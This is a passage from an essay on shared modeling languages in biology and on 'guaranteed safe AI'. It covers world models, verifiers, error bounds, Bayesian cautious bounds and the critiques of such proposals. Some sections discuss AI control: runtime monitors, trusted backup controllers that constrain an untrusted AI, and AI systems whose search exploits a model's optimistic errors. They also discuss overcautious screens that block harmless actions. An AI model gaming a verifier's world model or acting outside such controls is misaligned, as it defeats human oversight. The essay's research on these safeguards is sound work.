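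### Unification or shared grammar?

There is a good case for calling this unification. The glued epidemic model is one set of equations that covers what both its parts covered, and setting ν to zero recovers the infection model. In Mitchell's terms, it could count as a local theoretical unification, like the equations for malaria and the sickle gene. The language also seems to offer what Kitcher values, since it covers many phenomena with few patterns. CatColab uses the same mathematics for gene networks and for diagrams of the effects of a carbon-trading scheme, so a theorem about one applies to the other. Topos Institute hopes that, with enough translations, people could use a family of languages as if it were one "super-logic".

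The language is arguably a shared grammar because it contains no claims about living things. A modeler can use it to write that vaccines prevent infection or that they cause it. Ammann compares her most ambitious goal to the relational model behind SQL, the standard language for databases. A database can hold bird counts or payrolls without containing a theory of either. In Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, members of the CatColab project describe the search for ever more general languages as "essentially reductionist". They want to use category theory to create languages suited to particular subjects and make it easy to switch between them.

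The language is better described as a shared grammar, although some models written in it are small unifications. A biologist who knows that a gene network and a carbon-trading scheme have the same form can infer that both can contain feedback loops, but not which gene to disable. The software also records the parts and how they fit together, so a biologist can still run the infection model alone or replace the vaccination model. This avoids much of the loss that Fehr feared from merging models.

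The grammar is not completely neutral, however, because gluing adds up rates of change, and adding up models of single cells fails for Mitchell's slime mold. A modeler could write another part for the signals that starving cells send one another and glue it to the rest, but would first have to learn by studying the slime mold that its cells signal.

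## What a safety proof means when the biology is modelled in parts

ARIA's search for a common modeling language is part of a wider effort to guarantee the safety of AI systems by mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss the rare input that leads to disaster. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory has since cut failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. They want AI developers to offer similar guarantees. A guarantee against harm to people or ecosystems depends on biological models, all of which are partial.

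### A proof relative to a model

Suppose a cosmetics company uses an AI system to design fragrance ingredients. Under the proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, the company also needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. In this case, it relates an ingredient's structure to the number of people who become allergic to it. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that at most one user in 10,000 becomes allergic. The verifier is a program that checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model. The company makes only the ingredients that pass.

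In the formal version, the AI system follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ takes the policy and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the AI system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

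The guarantee is therefore always relative to m. A proof that ψ(π, m) is at most 0.0001 shows that at most one user in 10,000 will become allergic, provided that people and ingredients behave as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and this limit applies even to those at the top of the scale, which produce proofs short enough for people to read and check.

### Levels of world model

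They also grade world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. The right-hand column applies the scale to the fragrance example:

| Level | World model | Fragrance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | An AI system trained on past ingredients |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts allergy rates |
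| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | A program that proposes many pathways from molecule to allergy |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | One pathway, after toxicologists have checked every step |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A pathway derived from the behavior of atoms |
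| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A program that never suggests an ingredient outside a fixed list |

BioEmu2, the network that predicts protein shapes, would be at level 1. The *E. coli* model of Macklin and colleagues is closer to level 3, because its builders could trace an error to a particular enzyme. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write accurate models by hand for AI systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They suggest that AI could write those models as readable programs, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

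Only level 4 conflicts with Mitchell's view of science. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that never rules out anything the detailed system can do. Suppose each cell in a dish divides at most once an hour. A biologist replaces the exact number of cells with one of three labels. "Few" means up to 100 cells, "some" means 101 to 200, and "many" means more than 200. If the label is "few" now, there can be at most 200 cells in an hour, so the simplified model must allow "few" to stay "few" or become "some". If the label is "some" now, there may be anywhere from none to 400 cells in an hour, so the model must allow all three labels.

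With this model, the biologist can prove that a dish with "few" cells will not have "many" after one hour. The model cannot prove the same for two hours, or show how likely any change is. A model in which "few" always stays "few" would make stronger predictions but would be unsound, because 80 cells can become 160. In general, if f is the detailed rule for change and g is the simplified one, g must allow every label that could describe the result of f. Dalrymple and colleagues state the same condition for probabilities.

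Mitchell argues that because every representation is partial, biological descriptions are not guaranteed to translate into physical ones. A partial model can still be a sound abstraction, as the model of the dish is, even though its three labels leave out nearly everything about the cells.

The difficulty is the proof's starting rule that a cell divides at most once an hour. A level 4 model would have to derive this rule from the laws that govern atoms, but those laws permit faster division, since some bacteria divide every 20 minutes. The rule is a fact about the particular cells in the dish and how their ancestors evolved.

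Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They write that whether a molecule is toxic to people presumably depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so researchers have to infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty. A level 4 model of toxicity would therefore combine physics with a great deal of biological data, which could be wrong, as it can at level 3. Mitchell's conclusion holds here, but more because of evolution than because models are partial.

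Another difficulty is the amount of computation required, which Dalrymple and colleagues call immense. They hope to reduce it by building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Batterman and Green's work on bone suggests that this will be hardest where structure at a middle scale matters most.

### What the proposal allows

The proposal does not depend on level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete or make precise predictions, and that it may be a set of models instead of one. For human behavior, they recommend listing a range of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and checking the specification against all of them. A single system can also mix levels, with very rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

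In practice this comes close to integrative pluralism, because several partial models, each as rigorous as its subject permits, contribute to a judgment about one case. The safety guarantee then depends on whether the models are compatible. Assume-guarantee reasoning can prove that one submodel's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, but it cannot prove that either is true of human skin.

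### The risk that the proof leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that someone has proved an AI system safe for n steps relative to the model. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, the guaranteed probability of safety, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. Even a flawless proof therefore allows a risk of up to 9.5 percent. To guarantee a 99 percent probability of safety over the same 100 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0001.

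The formula is valid if the chance of error is at most 0.001 at every step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. If 0.001 is only the overall chance for each step, errors at different steps might never occur together, and the guaranteed chance of completing all 100 steps without error falls to 1 − 100 × 0.001 = 0.900.

A more serious limitation is that errors in biological models are usually present from the start rather than arising afresh at each step. If there is a 5 percent chance that a model omits an important cause, the proof leaves a risk of up to 5 percent uncovered even for a single step, and verifying the AI system over a shorter period will not remove that risk.

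Linked submodels add another source of error. In the fragrance example, the world model might have five, covering binding to proteins, the response of cells, absorption through the skin, the dose that makes a person allergic and how people use the product. Each makes an interface assumption. For example, the submodel of cells may assume that an ingredient binds in living skin as it does in a test tube. Suppose each assumption has a 0.02 chance of being false. Then

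risk of harm ≤ proved risk + chance that at least one assumption is false

If the proved risk is one in a million and each of five assumptions has a 0.02 chance of being false, the total risk is at most 0.000001 + 5 × 0.02, or about 0.10. Improving the proof to lower the proved risk to one in a billion barely changes this total, while testing the assumptions until each has only a 0.01 chance of being false roughly halves it. The 0.10 is an upper bound, not an estimate, because a false assumption may do no harm, but the proof does not cover what happens when an assumption is false.

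Engineers often multiply reliabilities instead, which here gives 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, and a risk of 0.096. But multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely. Suppose the biology could turn out in 100 equally likely ways, and each of the five assumptions is false in two of them. At least one assumption is false in 10 of the 100 cases if no two are false in the same case, but in only 2 if all five are false in the same two cases.

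Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption is true gives an estimate that is at worst slightly too optimistic when the assumptions are fairly reliable, but it can be badly wrong when they are less reliable. If each of five assumptions has a 0.2 chance of being false, multiplying gives 0.8⁵, or a 33 percent chance that all five are true. But if no two are ever false together, exactly one of the five is always false, and the chance that all are true is zero.

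Independence matters most when one check backs up another. Two screening tests that each miss 2 percent of harmful ingredients will together miss only 0.04 percent if their errors are independent. If both miss the same ingredients, they will together miss 2 percent, 50 times as many. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise multiply failure rates only for independent components. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that when a learned system uses the same data and representations to predict the future and to evaluate it, the prediction and the evaluation can fail together. Similarly, the laboratory tests for skin allergy tended to miss the same chemicals.

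A model's error rate can also rise when an AI system searches for outputs the model will accept. Suppose the AI system considers 1,000 ingredients, and the model correctly rejects 960, correctly accepts 20 and wrongly accepts 20. The model is right about 98 percent of the ingredients, but half of the ones it accepts are harmful. Wang and colleagues describe the general effect, in which optimization favors actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. A 0.02 chance of error measured on ordinary ingredients may therefore be much too low for the ones an AI system selects.

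### The worst case over several models

One way to handle doubt about a model is to use several and require the AI system to be safe according to all of them. Suppose three models predict that a new ingredient will make 0.2, 0.5 and 2 users in 10,000 allergic, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The average is 0.9, so the ingredient would pass if the company pooled the models as a forecast hub does. But it fails if it has to meet the limit in every model, because one of them predicts 2.

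*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the same idea for AI systems that keep learning. In safe policy improvement, the system keeps a set of plausible world models and changes its behavior only if it can certify an improvement under every model. So far the method has worked mainly in small, simple settings, and it needs a lot of data.

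The worst case is taken over only the models in the set. If all three allergy models leave out what happens when an ingredient reacts with air, even their highest prediction may be too low. Adding models helps if they leave out different things, but it also makes it more likely that at least one will predict harm from a harmless ingredient.

### A cautious Bayesian bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use data to decide which models to consider. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

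In practice some theories are more plausible than others. A Bayesian gives each theory a prior probability and then updates it by how well the theory predicted the data. Suppose this leaves three theories about an ingredient:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.08. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. Theory B has a probability of 0.25 and the running total is 0.95, so its share is 26 percent. Theory C's share is 5 percent. If α is 0.1, the method drops theory C and the highest remaining estimate of harm is 0.10, but if α is 0.01, it keeps theory C and the highest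 estimate is 0.90.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is never below the true risk, however much data comes in. With three theories equally likely at first and a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. With α that small, the method keeps theory C and rejects the ingredient, although C is very probably false.

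In a simple game used to test the method, a simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent did not know which of 1,024 possible rules determined the rewards. When α was close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a rule that used the average chance of harm.

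With 1,024 equally likely rules, the theorem guarantees 95 percent confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. At intermediate values of α, the method was more useful but lost this guarantee. The bound still held much more often than the theorem requires, but at large values of α the method usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions.

Bengio and colleagues built the game so that the true rule was always one of the 1,024. Their theorem requires this because it assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. A set of partial biological models will almost never meet this condition, because each model leaves something out and so none of them is the true theory of how people react to an ingredient.

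When the data are independent samples and the true theory is not among the candidates, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that predict the observations best, which may not be the ones that predict harm best. A theory that ignores reactions with air could predict every laboratory result better than its rivals and still underestimate allergies. Bengio and colleagues list the use of partial theories as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong.

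A related problem is that the data contain only recorded harm. One theory may predict how many people become allergic and another how many allergies doctors record. As long as doctors record every allergy, both theories predict the same observations. If mild cases go unrecorded, the second theory will fit the data better, but it is the wrong one to use for safety. A small α helps by keeping both theories in the set for as long as the records are reliable.

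### Overestimating harm on purpose

A model can also be safe to use because its errors all lie in the cautious direction. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's program, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model used in a safety proof must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature.

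In some parts of biology, a physical law can in effect replace a submodel. By conservation of mass, no more of an ingredient can pass through the skin than a person puts on it. A toxicologist can therefore drop the submodel of absorption and assume that everything gets through. If the cells would still receive much less than the concentration that activates them, the ingredient passes the safety assessment, and an error about skin absorption can't change that result.

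But no physical law sets a minimum for the dose that makes a person allergic. Toxicologists have to estimate that minimum from data on people or on other chemicals, and they can only guess how large a safety margin to add. The margins multiply along the chain of models, as errors do, so five twofold margins make the final estimate 32 times too high.

Overestimates like this block harmless actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed ingredients are harmful, and a cautious screen stops all 10 along with 30 percent of the other 990. It blocks 307 ingredients, 97 percent of which are harmless. A perfume company can accept that, but a hospital that needs new drugs may not be able to. Ammann discusses a biological screen that would check for one condition necessary for harm, without predicting the whole course of an illness, and acknowledges that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

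Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so collecting more data doesn't always help. The researchers suggest that a human mentor could show the AI system examples of harmless behavior.

### Monitors and backup systems

A proof made before an AI system starts work cannot show that the world model is failing. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The proof's guarantee is relative to the model, so it makes sense to use a monitor to check the model. In a hostile comment on Ammann's article, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection would be fair if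 the guarantee were about the world.

Delgrange suggests that the verifier also mark situations in which nobody has tested the model enough. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot that learned to work in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it is used by forklifts, which the robot has never encountered. Marking the route as uncertified would keep the robot out until it had more data. Similarly, if toxicologists had tested a biological model only on single chemicals, the verifier would mark plant extracts as uncertified.

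How well a monitor works depends on how fast errors show up. Suppose the world model predicts one allergy per 10,000 users, the true rate is three, and the monitor raises an alarm at four cases. Among the first 10,000 users, it has about a 35 percent chance of raising the alarm. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but push the false alarm rate above its present 2 percent. After 100,000 users the difference would be obvious, but by then about 30 people would have become allergic.

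Backup systems also require harm to be reversible. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller may act only while a simpler, trusted one could still bring the system back to safety. A hospital might let an AI system raise the dose from a drip only as long as stopping the drip would bring the drug back to a safe level in time. The proof then needs a model of how quickly the drug leaves the body, but not of everything the drug does. A backup controller cannot undo a skin allergy, which can last for years after the person stops using the product that caused it.

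### Specifications that need less biology

The company in the fragrance example could avoid most of these problems by proving the simpler claim that its AI system suggests only ingredients from a list that toxicologists have already approved. This would be a level 5 claim, since it concerns a computer program and a list.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, took this position in a comment on Ammann's article. He wrote that he and the physicist Max Tegmark had assumed that, for a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list. He was replying to critics who had assumed that the machine would need to predict the effects of any sequence on the human body, which he said he and Tegmark had never proposed.

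Proving that an AI system suggests only ingredients from an expert-approved list is the most convincing use of proof in biology, because it separates the question that mathematics can answer from the one that needs experts. The experts who write the list still rely on partial models, however, and may be mistaken. The restriction also removes some of the reason for using AI, since the system can find a new mixture of approved ingredients but not a new molecule.

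### Dickson's objection

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that researchers will not obtain strong proofs about the most serious AI risks. As Ammann quotes him, any proofs will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain errors, but nobody proved that it would land. He thought the problem would be worse in biology. To predict how a new biological agent affects people, he argued, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body, and they lack both the models and the initial measurements to do so.

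In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that such safety proofs would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The whole-cell models support his view that the proofs would be difficult. Simulating a single cell cycle of a minimal bacterium took six days, and a human body has more than 30 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a doubtful model yields a weaker guarantee. An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions that may be false, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

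The reply about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks. Someone who wants to cause harm needs to predict only one course of action that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every course of action the AI system might take. A model could therefore be good enough for planning harm but useless for proving safety.

The reply about assumptions is correct, and it is a good argument for writing world models. A regulator can question a stated assumption about how people use a lotion much more easily than one implicit in a neural network. But stating the assumptions does not justify much confidence in the result, because assumptions that have a 10 percent chance of being false still have that chance after they are stated.

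Dickson goes too far in holding that a proof would need a simulation of the whole body, because a cautious bound can sometimes replace a detailed model, as the example of absorption shows. The important question is how often biologists can find bounds that are both sound and useful. A model that permits every outcome is sound, but nobody can prove anything worthwhile with it. Ammann is hopeful that AI will help to build useful models. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the proposal and turned down an offer to be a coauthor, called the claim that such models are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration.

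The two sides disagree less about biology than they appear to. Ammann writes that the approach is best suited to fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Much of medicine and ecology does not fit that description. Proofs may still be useful there for particular links in a chain of models, but the case for a proof that covers the entire chain is weak.

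### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's change of direction

In 2024 Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but said that the hardest work is writing the model and the specification, which comes earlier. Progress since then has confirmed that AI can help with the proofs. Proving software correct had long been slow work for specialists. By the time of Ammann's reply to the critics, AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a standard test of theorem proving, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year.

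As AI does more of the proving, the model becomes the main obstacle to a guarantee about a biological system. AI can help with the modelling, for instance by searching the literature for possible causes or by showing experts a surprising consequence of the model they have written. But it can't deduce measurements that nobody has made. Toxicologists have clear results from human volunteers for only 66 chemicals, and reasoning about those 66 won't show how people react to a very different one.

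ARIA's plans have changed along with the technology. David Dalrymple's original thesis for its program proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess the consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Experts would audit the mathematical models the gatekeeper relied on. These models were supposed to work together across subjects, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a power grid model. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments to use the most powerful AI only within such systems.

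ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that general-purpose AI had improved faster than the program expected. Dalrymple therefore chose to expand the program's tools instead of investing in specialized AI systems to use them. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that ARIA moved £18 million for this purpose and that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

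The program now begins with cybersecurity, where much of the world model describes things that people designed. An engineer can look up what a processor instruction is supposed to do, but no such manual exists for a skin cell. Ammann also cites a past success in this field, the American military research program HACMS, whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. She lists medical devices, clinical trials and epidemics among the later applications.

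Ammann suggests that the aim for scientific models may have to shift from proving that a model is correct to proving that it is consistent. Such a proof would be useful in biology. A consistency check could reveal that two epidemic models use "susceptible" for different groups of people, provided each model defines the term. Inconsistent data also led Macklin and colleagues to discover that the published lifetimes of some *E. coli* proteins were wrong.

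However, models can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the world. Five submodels of skin allergy might use the same units and definitions, satisfy all of one another's assumptions, and still leave out reactions with air. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so she wants people to audit those most carefully. For the fragrance company, that would mean having a toxicologist audit the five interface assumptions while the machine handles the proof.
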